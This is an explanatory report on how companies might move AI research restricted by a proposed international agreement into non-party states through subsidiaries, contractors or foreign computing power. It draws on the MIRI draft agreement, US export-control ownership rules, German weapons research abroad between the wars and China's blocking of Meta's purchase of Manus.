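# Offshoring restricted AI research: non-party states, contractors and foreign cloud providers

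## What a restriction on AI research covers and where its reach ends

An international agreement to restrict AI research would bind only the states that join it, known as parties. Non-party states would not have to make declarations or admit inspectors. A company or government in a party state might therefore try to have restricted research done outside the parties' territory, through a foreign subsidiary, a contract research firm or rented computing power. This is offshoring, whatever the legal arrangement. The same problem has arisen in arms control, most famously in the nuclear trade, though AI research involves far less equipment than a uranium enrichment plant.

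No agreement of this kind is in force. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to open a dialogue on "super intelligence". The dialogue covers sharing testing methods and setting up a direct alert channel for serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of these reported terms limits research. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI think AI development needs to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026),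 but their opinions do not bind any state.

### A draft agreement and its thresholds

Detailed terms for a research restriction are found only in drafts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published one in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body to coordinate inspections and keep the rules current. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and concede that the political will to adopt the agreement does not exist.

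The draft measures AI training in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers, and the total used in a training run is a rough gauge of how big the run was. Hardware comes in H100-equivalents, one of which is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. The main limits are these:

| What the limit applies to | Level | Rule for parties |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | Above 10²² FLOP | The state reports it beforehand, and US and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it |
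| Further training of a model older than the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| A training run | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| A cluster of AI chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents | It must sit in a declared, monitored facility |

The outright ban starts at training compute a little below the 2025 frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art that summer, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

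The limit on clusters is meant to make the limits on training enforceable. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares them to a well-funded university lab's cluster. They would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, on the fairly optimistic assumptions that they use low-precision arithmetic and are busy half the time. The owner of an undeclared cluster could therefore secretly exceed the reporting threshold in about a week, which Scher and colleagues accept, but a prohibited run would take too long to be practical.

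### Why restrict research as well as training

A cap on training size limits capability only while the computing power needed for a given capability stays the same, and better algorithms keep reducing it. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer could then train it without telling anyone. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. A different approach to AI might need so little computing power that it would fall below thresholds designed for current methods.

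Training DeepSeek-V3 reportedly took 2.788 million hours of chip time. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares this with the 30.84 million hours for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used better chips for comparable or worse results. Some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers, and two models are thin evidence for any general rate of efficiency improvement. But even a gap a third that size would mean that capability can keep improving when hardware does not.

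*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading and a following country. In the model, a secret advance reaches the frozen frontier sooner as computing power grows, which leaves less time to respond. Cooperation holds through month 18.9 in the paper's worked example, or through month 31.8 if the cost of monitoring is halved. These dates depend on the example's assumptions, so they are not a reliable basis for planning. The mechanism would presumably apply to an advance made offshore as much as to one made in secret at home.

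The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- methods for spreading training across many scattered sites, outside monitored facilities
- better fabrication of AI chips
- better design of AI chips

Research on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis, is unrestricted as long as it does not advance general capability. A division of the technical body sorts restricted research into two classes, controlled and prohibited. Controlled research may go ahead, but the state must monitor it and open it to the division's review. No one may conduct prohibited research, and parties may not fund or host it. The division can move the boundary between the two classes as the field changes, so a controlled project could later become prohibited.

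Research also differs from training in that its findings are easy to bring home. If a team abroad discovers a better training method, its parent company can learn the method from a short document. The draft partly addresses this by allowing training runs above 10²² FLOP to use only techniques on an approved list. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a follow-up by the draft's first author, rates this kind of review as especially valuable because it may keep a covert project from scaling up its results on monitored chips. The review does not cover runs below the threshold or runs on unmonitored chips.

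This kind of monitoring depends on attested logging, which means recording what AI systems and chips did in a form that lets an outside inspector detect tampering. The draft provides for the components of such logging at declared clusters. Operators declare their workloads, the technical body has some of them rerun as a check, and cameras, power readings and mechanisms on the chips supply independent evidence. These measures require inspectors to know where the chips are and the owner to cooperate, so an undeclared cluster produces no record to check.

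### Territory, nationality and control

States claim authority over conduct on three main grounds. The strongest is territory, which lets a state regulate anyone's conduct on its soil. Nationality lets a state regulate its citizens, and companies registered under its law, when they act abroad. Control extends this authority to foreign companies that the state's own nationals own or direct. Host governments tend to resent claims based on control, because the company is on their territory and registered under their law.

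A state may forbid its citizens to do something in another country and punish them when they come home. But it may not send police or inspectors into that country without permission, a principle the Permanent Court of International Justice set out in the *Lotus* case of 1927. A group of states cannot create that permission by signing a treaty among themselves, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent.

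Larkmoor, a hypothetical firm, has its headquarters in state A, which is a party to the agreement. One of its engineers lives in state B and remotely operates chips in a data center in state C. Neither B nor C is a party.

In their notes, Scher and colleagues consider a very similar arrangement, in which a company in one state has an employee in a second who operates chips in a third. They explain that the draft bans many forms of assistance so that each state must stop the part of the work done on its own soil. This works well when all three states are parties. If only the company's state is a party, only that state has a duty. The draft obliges each party to prevent prohibited research "by any entity within its jurisdiction". How far that duty extends depends on the meaning of "jurisdiction", which is not among the twenty terms the draft defines.

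On a narrow, territorial reading, A must police what happens at Larkmoor's headquarters and can ignore the rest. A wider reading also takes in nationality and control. A's law can still apply to the engineer in B if the engineer is a citizen of A, but if the engineer is a citizen of B, A can act only through the employer. If a Larkmoor subsidiary owns the chips, A can claim authority over them through Larkmoor's control of the subsidiary. If Larkmoor rents them from a company in C, A can regulate only Larkmoor's decision to rent them. A negotiated text would need to settle these questions, and the draft leaves much of its detail to annexes that nobody has written.

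Whichever reading prevails, A's inspectors have no right to inspect sites in State C, which is not a party. Among parties, the draft's Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, can order a challenge inspection of a suspect site by consensus. The state concerned must open the site within 24 hours and may face up to 20 of these inspections a year. C has agreed to none of this, and it can decline if the Council asks it for information. Parties can watch C with satellites and other intelligence tools, and the draft encourages but does not require them to cooperate in this. MIRI's summary states that parties have no duty to enforce the ban on states outside the agreement, although they must assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to do so. The draft authorizes measures ranging from sanctions to, in extreme cases, cyber or military action. These might well frighten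 C into cooperating, but they give nobody a right to enter the data center and read the logs.

C could let inspectors in voluntarily. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it allows the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way arrangement with the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for Taiwan's chip industry. Other states that want good relations with the parties might follow Taiwan's example, but a state that earns money by hosting work its neighbors have banned has less reason to do so. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty, and all three acquired nuclear weapons.

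### People, models and computing power

To do AI research abroad, Larkmoor would need researchers, existing models, and computing power for experiments. These differ a good deal in how scarce they are and how easily a government can track them.

Few people have the skills for frontier AI research. Scher and colleagues estimate, mostly from the contributor lists of published models, that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They also report a common belief that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. Attendance at the top AI conferences is about 70,000, and Scher's later paper gives tens of thousands as a reasonable figure for the people relevant to frontier research. A government can track a fair share of a population that size by interviewing people and monitoring where they work. A specialist who moves to a non-party state has also probably left a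 job, applied for a visa and drawn a salary, all of which can leave records.

Scher expects that making the research a crime would itself deter much of it. Effort might fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, an estimate that Scher calls speculative. Even if it is about right for parties, it does not apply to B and C, where the research would still be legal and a researcher could do it openly for pay.

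Models are the easiest part of offshore research to obtain, because a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, are a file. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had openly released the weights of many. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement could stop people from using these open models, and aim only to prevent large modifications to them. The weights of the best proprietary models are harder to get, though Scher doubts that company security would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

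The evidence on computing power is mixed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 innovations used to train two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft, added up the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and noted the speed of the hardware where the paper gave it. About half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s. The experiments behind the original transformer used a total of about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight older chips, which is 1/250 of the level at which the draft requires a state to report a single training run.

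Eight H100s is half of what the draft lets anyone keep undeclared, so Larkmoor could buy the chips and run experiments of that size at headquarters without coming under chip monitoring. Moving the experiments to state C would add legal cover, because they break no local law there. This is a weakness in a regime built on tracking chips. Barnett reaches roughly the same conclusion, that caps on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

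Eight H100s is probably too low a figure for a working research program. Barnett counted only experiments that reached the published paper, which leaves out failed ones that may have used a lot of computing power. The count includes the first paper on each idea but not later work that tested it at larger scale. It also covers only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and only open models, which excludes work inside OpenAI or Anthropic. Some innovations used almost no operations but still needed a lot of hardware at once. ZeRO, a technique for splitting the training of a large model across many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s. However, the count may also overstate some needs, because these researchers mostly had plenty of computing power and little reason to conserve it, and a team working under a cap would learn to use less.

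Computing requirements are also rising. Excluding innovations that used negligible computation, the number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year, and hardware capacity grew about 2.1-fold. If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need around 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP.

The more serious objection is that researchers can develop an idea on a small cluster without learning whether it works at large scale. Scher cites the Google researchers Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, who observed that many ideas that do well in small experiments do badly in large ones, and Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that several of the most consequential innovations bring a different benefit at large scale than at small. Someone trying to advance the frontier would then need bigger clusters, which are easier to find. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably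 locate data centers of around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100.

These findings are compatible with Barnett's. Researchers can often find an improvement with a small cluster, but they often need a larger one to show that it matters. An offshore project could therefore be nearly invisible at first and become easier to detect as it moved to larger clusters. It is hard to say how much easier because, as Scher notes, nobody has publicly established how tightly computing power limits frontier research.

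### What automation changes

So far Larkmoor has needed its engineer. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of proposing, coding and running experiments, would reduce that need and might remove it. Scher wrote in June 2026 that the frontier companies were working toward this and that humans still mattered in the process, but expected AI systems to take on substantially more of the work within several years. A project needs both human experts and chips until research is automated, after which, in Scher's words, "only compute is needed". By the time an agreement came into force, AI systems might already be doing a large share of the research, or all of it.

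Moving research abroad has usually meant moving scientists or hiring them there, and most of the signs a government could look for (visas, resignations, payrolls) come from that. Larkmoor could instead run copies of an AI researcher on the chips in state C and do without the engineer in state B. State A's authority over its citizens abroad would then cover nobody on the project, and inspectors would learn less from interviewing known experts. One or two people at headquarters might still direct the work, and they would be within A's reach, but A would have far fewer people to watch and fewer potential whistleblowers.

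"Only compute" assumes that the project already has a capable enough model. Scher notes elsewhere in the same paper that automating restricted research would take unmonitored chips and the weights of an AI that can do the job. If Larkmoor's best model is its own, sending the weights to C begins on A's territory, so A can forbid it and try to detect it. If an openly released model is good enough, A has no transfer to forbid or detect. This is why Scher lists keeping such models from being built, and from spreading, among the measures that would support a research restriction.

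The 2025 draft was written for a different situation and fits this one less well. It concentrates on preventing large training runs, partly because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance AI research just by running. It warns that controls on running models would have to be more invasive. Running a model also takes relatively few chips, so to rule out automated research, inspectors would have to monitor virtually every cluster that might host it, and they have no access to the clusters in C.

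Automated researchers would still have to run experiments to test their ideas, with large-scale tests for the important ones, and the same chips would have to run both the researchers and the tests. Larkmoor might well need more computing power even as it needed fewer people. It would look abroad for unmonitored chips, perhaps as few as eight for an early idea and, if Barnett's trend holds, something like a thousand for a typical one by 2028.

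## Subsidiaries and laboratories in non-party states

Larkmoor's most direct route into state C is to own a laboratory there. Many AI companies already own foreign laboratories. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and left it in London, where its researchers were, and Microsoft has had a research laboratory in Beijing since 1998. OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in Europe and Asia. Companies open these offices to hire people who do not want to move, or to be near customers and regulators, so a foreign laboratory is weak evidence of offshoring. It would look more suspicious if it opened in a non-party state just after the agreement took effect and hired people whose projects had just become illegal at home.

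### The records a foreign laboratory leaves

Larkmoor would begin by forming or buying a company in C. A new company appears in C's company register, which outsiders can often read. Many countries' registers list directors and shareholders but not the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. The company should also appear in Larkmoor's tax filings in state A and, if Larkmoor is a large listed firm, in its published accounts. Buying a company creates more records, because the seller, the banks and the lawyers keep copies of the contract, and a competition authority may review the purchase.

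When an engineer transfers to the laboratory from headquarters, C's immigration office has a work permit on file, and A's tax office may notice that the engineer has stopped paying tax in A. If the laboratory instead hires people who already live in C, A's officials see at most a larger wage bill in the subsidiary's accounts.

Know-how and models are harder to trace than chips, which pass through customs. Model weights travel as a file, and the only record may be a log on Larkmoor's own servers. There is no record of what a transferred engineer remembers. Tax law can create a less obvious record of transferred intellectual property, because tax authorities usually require related companies to charge each other a market price for it, to stop them from shifting profits abroad. A company that obeys this rule writes down what it transferred and at what price, though a tax inspector might well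 not recognize the training method in the paperwork as restricted research.

Results come back in much the same way, as a file, a license or a conversation. The laboratory probably has no customers, so Larkmoor has to keep funding it, and those regular payments may be the easiest thing for A to notice.

A's officials or Larkmoor itself hold nearly all of these records, which is useful if A's government is trying to catch the company. If the government is helping the company or running the project itself, the other parties can rely only on C's public register, their own intelligence services and whistleblowers.

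### Corporate nationality and ownership tests

Even if A's officials find the laboratory, they will have difficulty getting it closed because the law treats the subsidiary as a separate legal person. The subsidiary owns its equipment, signs its own contracts and owes its own debts, and it normally has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated.

The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's 1970 judgment in *Barcelona Traction*. The company was incorporated in Toronto in 1911 and supplied electricity in Spain. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, and Belgium later sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders who, it said, held most of the shares. The Court rejected the claim by 15 votes to 1. It held that the injury was to the company, so the right to bring a claim belonged to Canada, where the company was incorporated and had its registered office, regardless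 of who held the shares. The Court reasoned that letting every shareholder's state sue would create competing claims and make international business insecure.

By this reasoning, a Larkmoor subsidiary incorporated in C is a national of C. But *Barcelona Traction* was about which state may bring a claim on a company's behalf. It did not decide how far a state may regulate companies that its nationals own. The Court also acknowledged that national courts sometimes look behind a company to its owners, for instance to stop people using it to evade legal obligations. A can therefore write a law that looks through the subsidiary. (Whether A answers to the other parties for what the subsidiary does is a separate matter.)

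Majority ownership is the simplest test for such a law. The United States adopted one in September 2025 for its Entity List, a register of foreign organizations to which exporters may not send controlled goods without a license. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that controls dual-use exports, had applied the list only to the organizations on it and to offices that were not legally distinct from them, such as branches. A listed company's subsidiary was not covered unless BIS listed it separately. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) explains that a listed company could therefore form a new foreign company and buy through it, and could have formed another by the time BIS listed the first.

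Under the new rule, the restrictions apply automatically to any foreign company in which listed organizations together own at least 50 percent. Indirect ownership also counts. If Larkmoor were listed and owned half of a holding company that owned half of a laboratory, the rule would cover the laboratory even though Larkmoor's economic stake in it would be only a quarter. If Larkmoor instead owned 49 percent directly and had a contract for everything the laboratory discovered, the rule would not apply automatically. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats a large minority stake or overlapping boards as a warning sign that obliges the seller to investigate further, and it can still list such a company by name.

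The rule moves much of the work from BIS to exporters. They can no longer rely on a list of names, and they are liable for an unlicensed sale even if they did not know who owned the buyer. An exporter who is unsure of the ownership percentage must determine it, apply for a license or find an exception. BIS concedes that ownership data is poor in some jurisdictions, and a company that wanted to hide a laboratory would presumably choose one of them.

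The rule was in force for only about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year on November 10, 2025. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to January 10, 2027, so as of early December 2026 a legally distinct subsidiary of a listed company is again outside the list unless BIS has named it. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce between the two countries. China extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 US organizations for the same two months, which Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) attributes to the latest round of trade talks. An ownership test that exists only in one country's regulations can evidently become a bargaining chip in an unrelated dispute, so parties to an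 AI agreement would do better to write theirs into the treaty.

Effective control is a broader test. US sanctions on Iran reach a foreign company if an American owns at least half of it, holds a majority of its board seats, or otherwise controls its actions, policies or personnel decisions. A test like this could cover Larkmoor's 49 percent stake. But to prove control, A would need contracts, emails and minutes, many of which would be in C. Majority ownership is easier to prove, but a test based on it is also easier for companies to avoid.

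Another approach is to look at where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. BIS used this test in a November 2026 rule on data centers that serve customers from China and other countries under US arms embargoes. A customer counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the customer is, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same rule requires new licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, but makes an exception for many buyers with American parents. A headquarters test would link Larkmoor's laboratory to A, however many holding companies stood between the laboratory and Larkmoor, at least until Larkmoor moved its headquarters.

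### German weapons research abroad, 1921–1933

The closest precedent for this route is German weapons research between the world wars, most of which the German armed forces organized themselves. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from having submarines, tanks, military aircraft and poison gas. The wording of some articles covered only German territory. Article 191, for example, forbade the construction or acquisition of submarines "in Germany". Article 179 also covered activity abroad, prohibiting Germany from sending military missions to other countries and requiring it to stop its nationals from leaving to train foreign forces. The Netherlands, Spain, Finland and Soviet Russia were not parties to the treaty and had no duty to enforce these restrictions.

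In July 1922 three German shipyards founded a Dutch company, Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS), with money from the German navy. It was meant to preserve submarine expertise. Hans Techel, who had directed submarine design at one of the yards, led its engineers. The staff worked in Kiel until 1925, when IvS settled its legal position with the Dutch government and eleven of them moved to an office in The Hague. Much of the design work still took place at the shipyards in Germany.

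IvS designed submarines for foreign navies, and yards in the Netherlands, Spain and Finland built them. A boat built in Cádiz and completed in 1930 was the prototype for Germany's Type I submarine. The *Vesikko*, launched in Finland in 1933, was the prototype for the Type II, and three larger Finnish boats contributed to the Type VII, which became the main German submarine of the Second World War. IvS employees reportedly also helped with crew training and sea trials, so Germans learned how the designs performed in service. To the host countries, IvS could pass for an ordinary engineering business with paying customers, as a Malaysian factory that made centrifuge parts for the Khan network did decades later. IvS was Dutch under the rule in *Barcelona Traction* but would have been German under a majority-ownership test.

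The army went to the Soviet Union. The historian Johnson, in *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration*, describes how it set up a secret office in 1921, Sondergruppe Russland, to find German firms willing to work there and help them negotiate. The usual arrangement was a concession, under which a foreign company leased and ran a Soviet factory and shared the profits with the state. From March 1922 the army also invested its own money, mainly in an aircraft works at Fili, outside Moscow, and a chemical weapons complex near Samara. Direct cooperation between the two armies followed, at these sites:

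| Site | Period of German work | What the Germans did there |
|---|---|---|
| Lipetsk airfield | Lease from 1925, closed 1933 | Trained pilots and tested prototypes from at least six of Germany's seven aircraft makers |
| Podosinki, then Tomka | Contract of August 1926, closed 1933 | Tested poison gas and ways to spray it from aircraft |
| Kama, at Kazan | From 1927, closed 1933 | Trained tank officers and tested designs from Krupp, Daimler and other firms |

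In an earlier War on the Rocks article, *Sowing the Wind*, Johnson estimates that nearly 1,000 Germans lived at Lipetsk over the years and traces Germany's Panzer I to IV tanks back to designs tested at Kama. The Germans also adopted the three-man turret from a Soviet tank. The gas experiments convinced the German army's leaders that gas would not suit the fast, mobile warfare they were planning. This was useful to know, and they could hardly have tested it at home.

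Much of the money came from the German state, though most of its legislators didn't know. Gordon's *Long Term Deception* (2018), published in a CIA journal, explains that the chancellor's office and Defense Ministry asked parliament for more than they needed for items such as parts and labor, then diverted the surplus to secret programs, including Lipetsk. Private firms also contributed, hoping to profit. The Soviets supplied the sites in return for the chance to study the technology and train their own officers beside the Germans. State C might want something similar from Larkmoor. A host with no AI industry could ask for access to the models, or for its own researchers to work in the laboratory, and value these more than rent.

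The research did better than the production. Most of the leased factories failed in the poverty of early Soviet Russia, but the bases lasted until Hitler closed them. According to War on the Rocks, the German army saved money by building and testing a few prototypes, while the armies it was trying to match had to maintain whole fleets. AI research should be even easier to move, since it needs no airfields or firing ranges.

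#### What the Allied inspectors could do

The Allies had far more access inside Germany than most arms inspectors have had since. Their Inter-Allied Control Commission, headquartered in Berlin, supervised the destruction of weapons and the conversion of arms factories. In one six-week period in 1924 it carried out more than 800 inspections. But the Allies had let the German Defense Ministry form a liaison office to deal with the inspectors, which obstructed them wherever it could. Staff at many sites knew in advance that inspectors were coming. The inspectors also investigated false rumors, including one about baby carriages that could be reassembled as machine guns.

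They had no right to enter the Soviet Union, so they could have discovered the bases only through traces in Germany: officers who left, parts that crossed the border and money that went missing. The Germans falsified all of these. Gordon describes how the army formally discharged officers before sending them to Lipetsk and reinstated them afterward. Lipetsk had its own customs office, so shipments could avoid the normal border posts, and aircraft flew there disguised as mail planes. The chemists at Podosinki traveled as employees of a company that supposedly dealt in agricultural products. A government that wanted to conceal Larkmoor's laboratory could alter the corresponding records in A just as easily, and it would have far fewer to alter.

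The secret came out through an unhappy business partner, the aircraft maker Junkers, which had lost a great deal of money at Fili. In December 1926 its owner leaked details to members of the German parliament. On December 3 the *Manchester Guardian* reported arms shipments from Russia to Germany and a secret plan between the two armies. The German government, which knew little of what its army was doing, lost a vote of confidence and fell.

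The Allies did almost nothing. They withdrew the commission on January 31, 1927, at British request, and its final report concluded that Germany had never intended to disarm. Work in the Soviet Union paused briefly, then resumed and grew, now with the approval of the German foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann. It peaked in 1931, with hundreds of people at the bases and thousands of German engineers and scientists at other Soviet sites. It ended in 1933 because Hitler was willing to rearm at home.

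Gordon thinks the commission's report had no effect because it contained no definitive proof of German deceit. Johnson blames a lack of will. Many British leaders sympathized with Germany and wanted it as a partner, the Americans were indifferent, and France could not act alone. Johnson's explanation fits the dates better, since the newspaper story was eight weeks old when the inspectors left. Gordon may still be partly right, because the story was mainly about arms shipments, and the Allies might have responded differently to proof of what was happening at Lipetsk and Kama. Either way, an AI agreement would need to address this problem with more than better detection.

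Historians also disagree about how much the research abroad achieved. Johnson considers it decisive and argues that Hitler could not have launched his wars without it. Gordon's account of the air force is more cautious. When Germany announced in 1935 that it had an air force, it flew transports painted to look like bombers, along with fighters that did not yet have suitable weapons. A dozen years of foreign research had given Germany designs and trained people, but its factories still needed several years to build the aircraft. Britain and France could see this happening and had time to respond, although they mostly did not. The delay would be shorter with AI, because a laboratory in C that trained a dangerous model would already have the finished product and could copy it in hours.

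The comparison has other limits. The victors imposed Versailles on a defeated Germany, whose army never accepted the terms, whereas states would join an AI agreement voluntarily. The Soviet Union was also unusually hostile to the treaty, and the victors had not invited any Russian government to the peace conference. Scher and colleagues expect their proposed coalition to attract nearly every other state, which would leave few such hosts, although Germany needed only one to train its pilots and test its tanks.

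### Manus and the reach of a home state

Germany helped its research move abroad, while China recently tried to stop the AI company Manus from leaving after most of the company had already gone.

Manus makes an AI agent, launched in March 2025, that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Its parent, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until the summer of 2025, when it laid off staff in China and presented Manus as a Singapore company, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). The American venture capital firm Benchmark had led a $75 million investment in May 2025. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) reports that incorporating in Singapore let the company avoid US restrictions on investment in Chinese AI. American law may therefore have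 been a bigger reason for the original move than Chinese law.

On December 29, 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta in a deal worth more than $2 billion. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* points out that the transaction formally took place outside China, because the buyer was a Delaware company and the seller's public-facing company was Singaporean. China would have had no authority over the deal if jurisdiction had depended only on where the companies were incorporated.

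China's Commerce Ministry announced on January 8, 2026 that it was assessing Meta's acquisition of Manus, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. On April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's top planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to withdraw from it. Its statement was one line long and did not name Meta, as OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) notes. The office that reviews foreign investment for national security risks issued the decision under measures in force since 2021. Zhou's *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) calls it probably the first publicly reported use of those measures to prohibit a foreign acquisition in AI.

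Meta complied, although it already owned Manus. From the beginning of June it barred Manus staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Later that month, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that earlier investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, planned to buy Manus back for $2 billion, and that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. In August Manus told users it would delete some of the data generated since Meta took over. By October it was operating independently again and had raised more than $500 million from investors including Tencent, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026).

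A home state can therefore undo a deal between two foreign companies, at least if that state is China. The commission has no enforcement powers in Singapore or California, and it did not explain in its statement why anyone there should obey. Those involved probably obeyed because they had something to lose in China. Manus had Chinese founders and investors, and Meta earns a lot of money from Chinese advertisers. If a party to an AI agreement had a small market and few investors abroad, it would have much less to threaten Larkmoor with, which is a reason for parties to enforce such orders together.

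China's claim also seems to have depended on Manus's origin, since by then the company was neither incorporated nor headquartered in China. An AI agreement could also use origin as a test, so that research begun in A would stay under A's control after the company moved. This would cover a parent that relocates its headquarters to escape A's control, but not a laboratory started from scratch in C with local staff and an openly released model.

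The order came late, however, and it concerned who owned Manus rather than what Manus did. The first public action by Chinese regulators in Digital Policy Alert's timeline came about half a year after the move to Singapore, and only once there was a foreign buyer. Larkmoor would not need to sell its laboratory to anyone, so a review of acquisitions might never cover it. Meta had also owned Manus for five months before it separated the two companies' systems. Manus could delete user data from that period, but if it had brought a restricted training method with it, Meta's engineers would still know how to use that method.

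## Contract research firms and remote staff

Larkmoor does not need its own laboratory in state C if it can pay an existing one to do the work. Drug companies routinely hire contract research organizations to run clinical trials, often abroad. A contract still leaves invoices and bank transfers in state A, but nobody has to emigrate or register a company. A payment to a firm with many customers also looks more ordinary than monthly transfers to a subsidiary that has no customers.

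The ownership tests in the previous section would not link the contractor to Larkmoor, because Larkmoor holds no shares in it and its ultimate parent may well have its headquarters in C. A test of effective control might cover a contractor that works only for Larkmoor and takes daily instructions from it, but probably not one with twenty clients.

The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues would bar parties from assisting prohibited research by procuring or supervising it, so A would have to stop Larkmoor from placing the order. But that clause doesn't cover controlled research, which parties have to monitor only within their jurisdiction. If jurisdiction means territory, Larkmoor could buy controlled research from C without any monitoring, even though it could do the same research at home only under supervision.

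The staff of a subsidiary generally know what their employer is trying to achieve, but a contractor may know only its own task. The client may receive a short report of the results while the code and logs stay in C. For Larkmoor, the risk is that an outside firm can sell what it learns to a competitor, or leak it, as Junkers did after losing money at Fili. If Larkmoor receives only results, it also doesn't acquire the skill that produced them.

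### What AI contractors sell

By 2026, AI companies were buying many parts of model development from outside firms. Surge AI, Mercor and Scale AI recruit people, increasingly professionals such as doctors and programmers, to write and grade training examples. Mechanize, a San Francisco startup, builds reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug, and software scores the result. The AI company uses the scores to train the model.

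Scher counts high-quality environments among the data that advances AI capabilities, and suggests keeping them from spreading. A rule for them would be hard to write. An environment for practicing accounting looks like work on a specific application, which the 2025 draft leaves unrestricted. A developer that buys several hundred environments for different office jobs is arguably improving general capability, but none of the suppliers would necessarily see that. Scher expects improvements in data to be hard to define in an agreement, and mentions cruder options, such as limits on the amount of AI-generated data or the subjects the data covers.

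Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous capabilities. An agreement would need more of this testing, because it is one way to notice that a model has improved when it should not have. But a developer choosing between two training methods also needs someone to test the resulting models, and an evaluator who receives two unnamed models may not be able to tell whether the job is safety testing or research on training methods.

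Consultancies and staffing agencies supply programmers who clean data, maintain clusters or make training code run faster. Most of this work would presumably stay legal. However, the draft restricts methods for spreading training across scattered sites, so a programmer assigned to speed up the connection between two data centers may be working on a restricted method.

The newest firms sell research by AI agents. Edison Scientific sells runs of an agent called Kosmos, which reads papers and analyzes data, mainly for natural scientists. Weco sells an agent that repeatedly rewrites a customer's code and tests each version against a measure the customer chooses. If the code trains a general-purpose language model and the measure is the cost of training it, the agent is doing restricted research under almost any definition, and no one at the contractor may have read that research.

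### What a contractor knows

Many laws on sensitive trade punish suppliers only if they know what their goods or services are for. US export rules define knowledge broadly, to include awareness of a high probability that a fact is true, which officials can infer from a deliberate failure to ask. This definition covers a contractor who ignores warning signs but not one who sees none, which is common in AI. Data labelers often work on code-named projects without learning who the client is. The workers in Malaysia who made centrifuge parts for the Khan network apparently did not know the end use either.

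Suppose one firm builds programming exercises for Larkmoor, another speeds up a training script, and a third compares two models. Each job is ordinary, and under a knowledge test none of the firms is liable, because none knows what the work is for. The person who planned the project does know. If that person is a manager at headquarters, A can prosecute. If it is the engineer in state B, who is a citizen of B, A may have trouble proving that anyone on its own territory understood the whole project. A firm in C that knows everything has broken no law of C, so its knowledge matters only if it also wants to do business with the parties.

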